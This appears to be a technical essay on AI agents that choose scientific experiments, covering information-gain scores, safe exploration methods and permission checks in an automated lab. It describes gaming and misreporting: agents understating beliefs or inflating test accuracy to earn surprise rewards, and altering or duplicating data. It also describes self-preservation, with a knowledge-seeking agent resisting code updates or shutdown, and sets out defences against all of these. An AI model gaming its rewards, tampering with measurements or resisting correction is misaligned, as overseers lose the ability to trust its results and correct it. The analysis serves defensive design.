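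Hou and colleagues prove that when noise is Gaussian and equally large everywhere, the reward is at least proportional to the information gained and is zero when nothing is learned. This sets a minimum reward for a given amount of information but does not guarantee that the more informative of two experiments earns more. The method also measures progress only after a result arrives, and one of the games took 20 million steps. A laboratory that can run only 30 experiments would do better to measure the scatter with a few repeats and use that value in the EIG formula.

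### Information nobody needs

A program can avoid noise and still learn the wrong things. The usual EIG score in active learning, BALD, counts information about all of a model's parameters, whether or not they affect any prediction that people will use. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a score called expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. People first specify the conditions *x*\* at which they want to predict outcomes *y*\*. The score of a candidate experiment *x* is then

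EPIG(*x*) = average over *x*\* of { *H*(*y*\* | *x*\*) − E[*H*(*y*\* | *x*\*, *x*, *y*)] }

This is the expected fall in uncertainty about the outcome at a randomly drawn target condition.

Suppose a laboratory needs to predict a reaction's yield at 60 °C, and measurements scatter by 1 unit. The surrogate's uncertainty is 3 units at 65 °C and 10 units at 200 °C, where nobody has measured. The BALD score is 1.7 bits for 65 °C and 3.3 bits for 200 °C, so an agent using BALD would measure at 200 °C. Suppose also that the outcome at 60 °C has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome at 65 °C but only 0.05 with the outcome at 200 °C. For bell-shaped uncertainties, the information that one outcome gives about another is −½ log₂(1 − correlation²). EPIG is therefore 0.32 bits for 65 °C and 0.002 bits for 200 °C, so an agent using EPIG would measure at 65 °C instead.

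The gap between information about a model's parameters and information about the predictions a user needs has no upper limit. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider a Gaussian process whose user needs predictions only between 0 and 1, and place measurements at *M*, 2*M*, and so on up to *M*². As *M* grows, there are more measurements, and they lie farther from the interval the user cares about. The information about the model's parameters goes to infinity, while the information about any prediction between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

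In one of their experiments, a simulated classification task, programs could choose 50 examples to label from a pool of 100,000. BALD picked extreme examples and ended up far less accurate than random selection, while EPIG did well. A larger pool made BALD worse because it contained more extreme examples. In another experiment, programs had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG had a large advantage there, and a smaller one when every digit mattered.

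EPIG can take more computation than BALD. However, *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that a program using a Gaussian process doesn't have to average over possible results, because they don't affect the model's uncertainty.

Engineers often need one particular prediction, such as the concentration of a pollutant where a town draws its water. Goal-oriented design scores measurements by how much they reduce uncertainty about that quantity. Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, compare two ways of allocating measurements. One greatly reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters but barely changes the prediction, while the other narrows the prediction sharply despite leaving more uncertainty about the parameters. In their simulation of a substance carried by flowing water,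 sensor placements chosen by ordinary EIG were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

Jakeman and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about a dangerously high concentration should count for more than uncertainty about a low one. Their scores let people give more weight to the harmful end of the predicted range, the worst-predicted locations and the possibility of unlucky data. EIG counts every bit of information equally, whatever it is about.

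These methods give overseers a setting with a clear meaning. A chemist who could not choose a weight for information in bits can usually say which temperatures matter. But a program given only the target conditions assigns almost no value to surprises elsewhere, such as a new reaction that the measurement at 200 °C might have revealed. People who want such discoveries could reserve part of the budget for them.

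### Surprise measured by the agent's own beliefs

AutoDiscovery is designed to find surprises without being given a research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues tested it on 21 data sets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science (*AUTODISCOVERY*, 2025). In each computational experiment, a language model proposes an analysis, predicts its result as a hypothesis, and writes and runs the code. The program measures surprise by how far the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis.

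To estimate that belief, the software asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. It represents the belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts. If *k* of the first *n* answers are "true" and *m* of the second *n* are, the distributions are

before: Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), with mean (1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

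after: Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *m*), with mean (1 + *k* + *m*) / (2 + 2*n*)

The code combines the two sets of answers because the model does not do so reliably. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan initially had a mean of 0.96. When Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements, its answers implied a belief of 0.51, as if it had held no view beforehand. The code's formula for combining the answers gave 0.74.

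The program counts a result as surprising if the mean crosses 0.5. It uses these surprises to guide a tree search, in which each hypothesis can lead to follow-up hypotheses. It scores each branch by adding the share of its hypotheses that were surprising to a bonus that is larger for branches with fewer visits. Suppose there are two branches, one with 12 surprises in 30 visits and the other with 3 in 10. With the bonus at its standard weight, their scores are 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and 0.30 + 0.86 = 1.16, so the program continues with the second branch.

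With 500 hypotheses per data set, this search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than rival methods and performed best on 17 of the 21 data sets. It did no better than a search without the exploration bonus when it used the reasoning model o4-mini instead of GPT-4o.

These figures measure what surprised the language model. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses surprised people. They had three annotators, each with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, assess each hypothesis. Of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had found surprising, 67 per cent also surprised the annotators (95 per cent confidence interval: 63 to 71 per cent). The figure was 11 per cent when the search was guided by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising.

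The gap is large, but "experts" is a generous term for the paper's annotators, who did not need a degree in the subject of the data and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those who knew the subject well were surprised by 62 per cent of the hypotheses. The annotators also found the hypotheses no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches, so the study supports the measure as a guide to surprise but not to scientific value.

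The measure also has a weakness, because the same language model proposes the hypotheses and supplies the beliefs that determine whether they earn a reward. Suppose the software collects ten answers before the result and ten after.

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1 |
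| 6 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0 |

The result is equally convincing in all three cases, but only the models that began with a lower belief earn a reward. A model that leaned towards the hypothesis could therefore create a surprise by understating its belief. Claiming complete uncertainty works best, because any movement away from exactly 0.50 counts as a crossing. Understating the belief too much can fail. If a model gives no "true" answers before the result and nine after, the mean ends at 0.45, which is still below 0.50, so the model earns nothing.

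This weakness follows from the formula, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report any model understating its beliefs in this way. They used the reward only to steer the search, not to train the language model, so the model had not learned to answer strategically. Training a model to earn this reward would give it an incentive to understate its beliefs.

The search can still be rewarded for errors in the estimated beliefs. The main runs used 30 answers, not ten. If a model answers "true" 60 per cent of the time, there is an 18 per cent chance that 15 or fewer of 30 answers will be "true", which puts the mean at or below 0.50. A confirming result would then count as surprising only by chance, and the search would favour that branch.

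Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. They had found that yes-or-no answers exaggerate beliefs, since a model that leans moderately towards a hypothesis may answer "true" nearly every time. The revised software offers five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", plus the option not to comment, and bases the reward on how far the mean moves. An honest answer that moves the mean from 0.58 to 0.73 now scores 0.14, but an understated one that moves it from 0.33 to 0.59 still scores more, at 0.26. If the reward depends only on the size of the move, even the case with no "true" answers beforehand is rewarded, and it has the highest score, at 0.37.

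EIG can be manipulated in the same way when a language model supplies the probabilities. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, a test that is right 60 per cent of the time has an EIG of 0.02 bits. An agent could raise that score to 0.65 bits by falsely reporting that the test is right 99 per cent of the time.

### Observations the agent can alter

An agent may also be able to change the data. Theorists have studied this possibility with idealised agents. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed one designed purely to learn. It has no teacher or external reward, and its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

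In the same year, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what such an agent would do with a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation. A laboratory equivalent would be an editable script that processes instrument readings before the surrogate model receives them. Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

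- A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent sets it to show observations that satisfy the goal, if that is quicker than achieving it.
- A prediction-seeking agent sets it to show a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for it.

The knowledge-seeking agent starts by assigning a probability to every world that might be the real one. Each observation rules out the worlds in which it would not have occurred, and the agent tries to rule out as much probability as it can. Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, all of which contain a delusion box. A real experiment might give one result in four of them and another result in the other four, so it would rule out half. If the agent programs the box to display a string of digits, those digits would appear in all eight worlds, so seeing them rules out nothing.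 In the EIG formula, the outcome has no entropy because the agent already knows it, so it carries no information.

Orseau's original agent sought observations with high entropy. This works in a deterministic world, where an observation can be unpredictable only because the agent lacks knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are then the same thing. The two goals differ when outcomes are partly random, and noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains. The noisy TV distracts it too. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) with an agent that seeks information gain and does not count noise as information.

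The theory gives a good reason to prefer information over reward as an aim, but real agents violate several of its assumptions. The ideal agent considers every world that a computer program could describe, including worlds in which it has tampered with its own data. No computer could run such an agent, and an ordinary surrogate model is fitted as if every row in its data file were a genuine measurement.

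Suppose the surrogate's uncertainty about the result at some setting is 10 units, and measurements scatter by 1 unit. One measurement gives 3.3 bits of information and reduces the uncertainty to about 1 unit. If a faulty or altered script writes the same reading to the file ten times, the surrogate treats the copies as ten independent measurements. The calculated gain rises to 5.0 bits and the uncertainty falls to 0.3 units, although the copies add no information about the result. A model that accounted for duplicated rows would show no gain from the copies.

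A second assumption is that the agent pursues knowledge itself. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually reward the agent with a number meant to represent information gain. In Ring and Orseau's terms, that produces a reward-seeking agent, whatever the number is supposed to measure. If the agent can change the number directly, the argument about knowledge-seeking agents gives no reason to expect that it won't.

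Ring and Orseau also argue for their main points without fully proving them. Their statement about the delusion box concerns an ideal agent that knows the true environment, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally.

Seeking only knowledge does not make an agent accept correction either. In a second version of the thought experiment, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge-seeking agent still avoids fooling itself, but it tries to prevent changes to its code so that it can keep learning. The environment includes people who want to update or shut down the software, so the agent has reason to resist them too.

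*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a different solution, defining the agent's aim in terms of the state of the world it infers instead of the observations it receives. An agent that wanted a high yield in the flask would then gain nothing by forging a high reading, provided it knew the reading was forged. The proposal requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious accidents anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

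### Defences

The easiest precaution is to record the agent's beliefs before each experiment in a file it cannot edit. This stops the agent from changing its earlier belief after seeing the result, but not from deliberately understating it from the start. Developers can discourage understatement by also scoring the recorded belief against the outcome. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, an agent does best on average by reporting its true belief. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of a hypothesis but claims to be 50 per cent sure loses 0.71 bits on average, while one that is 58 per cent sure and makes the same claim loses only 0.02 bits. Small understatements therefore still carry little penalty, and in AutoDiscovery's original formula a small one was enough to earn an undeserved score.

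Recorded claims about an experiment's accuracy are easier to check. If a record claimed 99 per cent accuracy for a test that is right only 60 per cent of the time, the paired repeats described earlier would soon show that the claim was false.

Developers can also take the beliefs from a separate model that neither proposes experiments nor is rewarded for them. The proposing agent then cannot lower the prior belief by changing its own answers, although it might still word a hypothesis so that the observer misjudges it. The observer also has to be well informed, or established facts will count as discoveries. For a similar reason, Agarwal and colleagues suggest including the scientific literature in the measure of surprise. Two models with similar training may share the same gaps, so a separate observer helps only to the extent that its knowledge is different from the agent's or better.

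The held-out experiments that can reveal a wrong model also make gaming harder, provided the agent cannot see their results. Watching noise does not help it predict those results, and neither does irrelevant learning if people choose the held-out experiments from the conditions they care about. If the score rewards improvement, however, an agent can appear to have learned a great deal by starting with deliberately poor predictions. Comparing its final predictions with those of a fixed reference model prevents this. Holding out experiments leaves fewer for the agent to learn from, and repeated scoring on the same ones lets it gradually adapt to them.

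These scores are of little use if the agent can change the measurements. A laboratory can give the agent read-only access to the raw instrument files and use a fixed script to calculate results from them. The agent can still analyse a copy, but only the fixed script's output counts towards the score. Giving each physical run its own identifier would also expose duplicated readings like those in the example above.

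AutoDiscovery needs more freedom than this because its purpose is to write new analyses. Agarwal and colleagues warn that its agents can damage their software environment by installing unsuitable packages, and sometimes refer to variables that are not in the data. When they checked 175 analyses of one data set, they found that the agents had carried out about 98 per cent faithfully. But errors can be more common among the surprising results that the search selects. Suppose 2 per cent of analyses are faulty and always give a surprising result, while 10 per cent of sound analyses give one. About 17 per cent of the surprising results would then be errors, so an independent program should repeat those analyses before the search builds on them.

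Protected code cannot stop an agent from choosing conditions under which the instrument fails. For example, a sample that is too concentrated can saturate a detector, and the data file will contain a wrong reading even if no one has altered it. Laboratories can catch some of these cases by running reference samples with known values at settings close to those the agent tends to choose.

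## Exploring safely when the danger limit is unknown

A reaction can overheat and a test can damage an engine, so the people in charge want the agent to stay within safe limits. For a new material or process, nobody may know where those limits are. The agent then has to learn them from experiments, and the experiments that reveal the most about the limits may also be the most likely to exceed them.

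An experiment that shows only whether a setting is safe is most informative when the odds are even. Its expected information gain about that question is then 1 bit, but it has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the limit. An experiment with a 1 per cent chance of crossing provides only 0.08 bits. A better option is to measure something that gives warning before the limit is reached. If a reaction must stay below 100 °C, for example, a reading of 85 °C shows that 15 °C of margin remains. Most methods for safe exploration rely on measurements like this, plus an assumption about how much the reading can change from one setting to the next.

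### Penalties and prohibitions

Earlier, a risk weight *κ* of 10 was enough to make the laboratory prefer the harmless test A to test C, which had a 5 per cent chance of a toxic release. But C could gain at most 0.72 bits, because the laboratory was choosing between only two hypotheses. A test that settled a question with 16 equally likely answers would gain 4 bits. With the same *κ*, it would score above zero at any chance of a release below 40 per cent. A weight that is high enough for a question with two possible answers can therefore be too low for one with many.

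A hard constraint avoids this weakness. If the laboratory forbids any test with more than a 1 per cent chance of a release, it cannot run C, however much C would reveal. Running A instead yields about 0.30 bits less information, and three more runs of A would make up the difference.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend weighting the score when breaking a limit is undesirable but not critical, and using a threshold when a bad experiment would be expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. A common weighted score multiplies expected improvement by the probability of staying within the limits. The two quantum-dot candidates from earlier had expected improvements of 0.4 and 2.0. If the first is 99 per cent likely to stay within the limits and the second 50 per cent, they score about 0.4 and 1.0, and the program picks the second.

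The word "constrained" can therefore mislead a buyer of optimisation software. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) explains that in constrained optimisation only the final answer has to respect the limit, while in safe optimisation every experiment must. *VABO* (2021) describes a compromise in which the program has a fixed budget for violations and can search faster as a result. This suits industrial systems that tolerate small, brief violations, but not work involving toxic gas.

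### SafeOpt, step by step

A risk threshold is reliable only when the risk is estimated accurately. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that learns which settings are safe as it searches. The original version uses a single measurement as both the objective and the safety check. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to handle safety limits separate from the objective when tuning robots.

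Suppose a chemist wants the feed rate that gives the best yield, and the reaction's peak temperature must stay below 100 °C. The chemist knows that increasing the feed rate by 1 millilitre per minute raises the peak by at most 8 °C.

1. People supply at least one setting that they know is safe, here 2 ml per minute.
2. The program runs it and uses a Gaussian process to calculate a range for the peak temperature, which is the prediction plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Suppose the range is 64 to 76 °C.
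3. The program certifies every setting that would respect the limit even in the worst case. Since (100 − 76) / 8 = 3, it certifies rates up to 5 ml per minute.
4. It makes two lists of certified settings. One contains settings that might give the best yield. The other contains "expanders", where a favourable result would allow it to certify new settings. At 5 ml per minute, the predicted range might be 76 to 100 °C. If the peak there turned out to be 76 °C, rates up to 8 ml would be safe.
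5. It runs the most uncertain setting on either list, updates the model and returns to step 3. If the range at 5 ml narrows to 84 to 92 °C, the certified set grows to 6 ml.

Expanders can look like poor choices because their yields may be low. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler program that always ran the certified setting with the highest optimistic prediction. In simulations, the simpler program sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-value settings at the edge of the safe region. An overseer who rejects experiments for their low expected yield could cause the same problem.

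Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Bad electrode configurations are often painful. An ordinary optimiser soon chose a configuration below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the configurations it could reach.

### The guarantee and how it fails

Sui and colleagues prove that, for a *δ* chosen by the user, there is a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that SafeOpt runs no unsafe experiment in the whole campaign and eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe setting overall. If rates of 7 to 9 ml were dangerous and 10 ml were safe and excellent, SafeOpt would never find 10 ml. The guarantee applies to each campaign separately, so with *δ* at 1 per cent, a laboratory that ran 50 independent campaigns could have up to a 39 per cent chance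 of at least one unsafe experiment.

The proof assumes that the starting setting is safe, that people know how fast the response can change, and that the measurement noise averages zero and stays within a known bound. It also assumes that the response is compatible with the kernel, the formula the Gaussian process uses for how similar the results of nearby settings should be. Finally, people must know an upper bound on the response's norm, a measure, defined by the kernel, of how sharply the response varies.

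These assumptions determine how wide the ranges in step 2 must be. In the original proof, the number of standard deviations on each side is the square root of

2*B* + 300 *γ* [log(*t*/*δ*)]³

where *B* comes from the bound on the norm, *t* is the number of the current experiment, and *γ* is the most information that *t* measurements could provide. At the tenth experiment, with *δ* at 1 per cent and *γ* at only 1, this comes to more than 314 standard deviations. Such wide ranges would leave almost nothing to certify, so programmers usually use 2 or 3 standard deviations instead, which invalidates the guarantee.

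Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated response. They also tested a newer formula that gives narrower ranges but keeps the guarantee. With *δ* at 1 per cent, the guarantee would allow about 100 unsafe runs in 10,000.

| How the program set its ranges | Runs with an unsafe experiment |
|---|---|
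| Always 2 standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, with the norm set too low (2.5) | 1,338 |
| Newer formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The last row shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. However, Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because it may make the ranges so wide that the safe set never grows. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the bound from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

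Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, LoSBO, bases safety only on the maximum rate of change and the maximum noise. A chemist can assess a limit such as "no more than 8 °C per millilitre", but it may still be wrong. Reactions that release heat speed up as they get hotter, so the temperature can rise gently at first and then run away. If the peak rises by 20 °C per millilitre above 5 ml, the certified rate of 6 ml could reach 112 °C. The agent can't simply measure the rate of change beforehand, because those measurements would have to be safe too.

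The noise assumption fails if an instrument has a constant error. With a thermometer that reads 10 degrees low, the program could certify a setting that reaches 110 °C, and repeating the measurement would not reveal the error. Some dangers may not show up in the measurements. Peng (2026), in *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, proves that no controller can remove the part of its error that depends on something its instruments do not record. Peng's examples include the age of a reagent, exposure to humidity and clogging, which people notice when working by hand but automation may miss. Adding a sensor, or a technician's inspection before each run, may therefore improve safety more than a better algorithm.

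The kernel can be wrong as well. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) finds that SafeOpt breaks its limits when the kernel does not suit the response, and offers a method that aims for a chosen rate of violations instead. That is useful if the limit is a quality standard, but a laboratory would not want to use it where a violation could cause an explosion.

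### Safe active learning and results from real equipment

A laboratory that wants to map a response rather than optimise it faces the same conflict. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter et al. (2015) use one model to classify settings as safe or unsafe, and choose informative measurements by their entropy. They derive an upper bound on the probability of failure and test the method on keeping an inverted pendulum upright. They intend the method for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines.

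As shown earlier, a program that measures where it is most uncertain tends to choose the edges of its range. In safe active learning, the edge of the permitted region may be the danger limit. The path between settings also matters, because an engine cannot jump from one speed to another. Tebbe et al., in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, assess safety along the whole path and validate their method on an engine.

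Several studies report how often safe methods cross the limit in practice:

- In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a program had to keep the water in a set of tanks between 45 and 87 per cent full. Without the safety layer, one tank briefly fell to 44.8 per cent. With it, there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds.
- *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports no violations in five trials for each of three methods that restrict experiments to a certified set.
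- *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study in which safe optimisation reduced violations by about 80 per cent while tuning equipment that separates isotopes.
- *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) found violations much less likely with safe methods on two accelerators, where a violation can interrupt the beam.

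These results support safe methods over ordinary search, but they do not show that the failure rate is very low. After five trials without a violation, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent per trial, at 95 per cent confidence. An 80 per cent reduction also leaves a fifth of the violations, which would be a poor result if each one destroyed the equipment.

A method designed for safety can be less safe than one that isn't. In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), SafeOpt with tuned kernel settings broke more limits than constrained optimisation. SafeOpt kept sampling near the edge of its safe set to enlarge it, even though the best setting was far from the limit. Holding the kernel settings fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search. The team chose constrained optimisation with extra safety measures for the real machine.

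*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) also found that violations occurred mainly while the program was expanding the safe set. Larger margins reduce violations but require more experiments. The paper advises combining the algorithm with physical interlocks and emergency shutdowns, which do not depend on the surrogate's accuracy. A laboratory could also stop expanding the safe set once it contains a good enough recipe.

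### Overdose control in drug trials

Doctors running early cancer trials face this conflict. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a set proportion of patients, say one in three, have serious side effects. Much lower doses may do little for patients and reveal little about where the maximum is. Escalation with overdose control, a method the statisticians James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks proposed in 1998, limits the probability that the next dose is above the maximum, commonly to 25 per cent.

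Suppose the maximum is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 mg, and the risk of a serious side effect is proportional to the dose, reaching one in three at the maximum. Under the rule, each group of three patients gets the highest dose that has less than a 25 per cent chance of exceeding the maximum.

| Patients with serious side effects | Chance that 20 mg is too high | Chance that 30 mg is too high | Proposed dose |
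|---|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 25% | 50% | 10 mg |
| 0 of 3 at 10 mg | 13% | 37% | 20 mg |
| 0 of 3 at 10 mg, then 0 of 3 at 20 mg | 1% | 19% | 30 mg |
| 0 of 3 at 10 mg, then 1 of 3 at 20 mg | 8% | 37% | 20 mg |
| 0 of 3 at 10 mg, then 2 of 3 at 20 mg | 33% | 66% | 10 mg |

As in SafeOpt, results at one dose provide evidence about the next, and the strength of that evidence depends on the assumed curve. If side effects rose more steeply than the model allows, treating three patients at 20 mg without trouble would be weaker evidence that 30 mg is safe.

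The rule only proposes the next dose. Clinicians review the patients before anyone receives it, and they can choose a lower dose or stop the trial. The model in this example records only whether a serious side effect occurred, but clinicians may also know that two patients had worrying blood tests or that a side effect appeared late.

Trial protocols typically let clinicians give less than the proposed dose but not more. This keeps the trial within its overdose limit, because a lower dose cannot have a higher chance of exceeding the maximum. However, clinicians learn less about 30 mg from treating three more patients at 20 mg than from treating three at 30 mg, and some patients may receive a dose too low to help them. A laboratory could use the same one-way rule by letting its staff replace a proposed experiment with a milder one without further approval.

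### Why an agent cannot try everything

SafeOpt gives up any setting that it can't reach safely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show why some sacrifice of this kind is necessary. They study asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in any world a computer program could describe, the agents' choices eventually become as good as the best available from their current position.

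Their theorem says that, for any event, such an agent will eventually either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan only a finite number of times. There is a possible world, consistent with everything it has seen, where one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
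2. An agent that must do well in every possible world cannot ignore that one, so it has to keep trying every plan.
3. If one of those plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated tries will eventually do so. With a 1 per cent chance each time, the agent has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 tries.

The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Its conclusion concerns an unlimited future, so it doesn't predict an accident in a campaign of 30 experiments. But it does mean that developers can't promise an agent will find the best option in every environment without ever risking disaster. An agent can avoid this result by starting with reliable knowledge of what is dangerous, or by accepting that it may never find the best option.

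### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor do its exploring. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor act, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When Mentee chooses for itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over the choice falls to zero.

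The test of Mentee used a simulated ten-by-ten grid containing rewards and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and also better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed 6.7 per cent of its choices to the mentor. At that rate, a laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need a person to choose 67 of them.

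Mentee explores only what its mentor is willing to try, which limits what it can learn. If chemists never use a certain solvent, Mentee may never discover that it works. Mentee can also run into danger when it acts on its own beliefs, because the proof covers its long-run performance, not its overall safety.

A mentor can either choose actions for an agent or veto actions the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto when the mentor can recognise danger, because it interferes less with the agent. But people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. It may therefore be safer to have an experienced chemist choose the experiments than review the agent's proposals.

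### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

When no mentor is available, an agent can calculate risk more cautiously. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider the case where one of several theories is correct but it isn't known which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could hide a high estimate from the correct one. Using the highest estimate is safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every action, so they use the highest estimate among the plausible theories.

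To decide which theories are plausible, the program ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories about an experiment:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |

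The average chance of harm is 4.7 per cent. With *α* at 0.1, the program drops the third theory, because its 5 per cent share is less than a tenth of the total, and estimates the chance of harm at 4 per cent. With *α* at 0.04, it keeps the third theory and the estimate rises to 60 per cent. A laboratory that rejects anything above 5 per cent would run the experiment in the first case and reject it in the second. If *α* is too high, the cautious method can give a lower estimate of harm than the average.

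Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the probability that the program initially gave the true theory, then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate. If that initial probability was 5 per cent and *δ* is 1 per cent, *α* must be below 0.0005. At that level, the program keeps even very unlikely theories, so a single theory that predicts a high chance of harm can block an experiment. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory is not on the list.

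In the simulated test, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The most rewarding actions were therefore the most dangerous. With a very low *α*, the program rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With *α* near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple average.

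The risks allowed in individual experiments also add up over a campaign. In the same test, even a program that knew the true chance of harm allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10 per cent risk. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93 per cent. At 1 per cent per experiment, a campaign of 30 experiments would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one accident. People who set a limit for each experiment should therefore derive it from the risk they would accept for the whole campaign. To keep the total below 1 per cent over 30 experiments, the average risk per experiment can be no more than about 0.03 per cent.

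## Permissions, rule checks and screening before an experiment runs

A limit on risk protects a laboratory only if the agent cannot bypass it. Engineers therefore place separate software between the agent and the instruments. The agent can request an experiment, but the instruments run only requests that pass a series of checks.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* reports a test of this arrangement at the University of Toronto. The researchers wanted to know which of six oxidants makes the most of a dye compound from a simple starting material. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 drafted the design, and chemists reviewed it and prepared the plate by hand. The plate had 28 wells, covering each oxidant in four amounts plus four controls. The agent's job was to measure the wells by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Each measurement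 takes one injection.

### One request, from agent to instrument

The agent first drafted limits for the whole campaign: the objective, the wells it could measure, the method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approved them once, on a card in the project's chat room. A separate switch allowed the agent to act, and the researcher could turn it off at any time. After that, a request to measure a well, say E4, went through these steps:

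1. Software on the laboratory server checks that the request is valid, the emergency stop is off and the campaign is active. It also checks that E4 is an approved well and not already in the queue, that injections remain, and that the method is the approved one.
2. The database service confirms that the agent is working for someone with access to the project and that the sample exists. It then opens a measurement record.
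3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserves the instrument, compares the method with its own approved list, and checks that the queue has room.
4. The software watches for a failed start. The instrument's safety interlocks remain in force throughout.

Two programs on different computers check the method, so an error in one would not be enough to let an unapproved method through.

These steps control what reaches the instrument, but none of them assesses whether a proposed experiment is chemically hazardous. This gap mattered little here, because people had already mixed the chemicals and the agent could only measure the results. If an agent also mixed reagents, someone would need to assess the hazards before anyone approved the agent's limits.

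### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled execution | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

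When the software blocked the injection that the researcher had not yet enabled, the agent posted the request in the project room and waited for a person to act. This was the only refusal that tested human authority. The others prevented duplicates and conflicts over the instrument. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign provides little evidence about how well the method and budget checks would stop an agent that tried.

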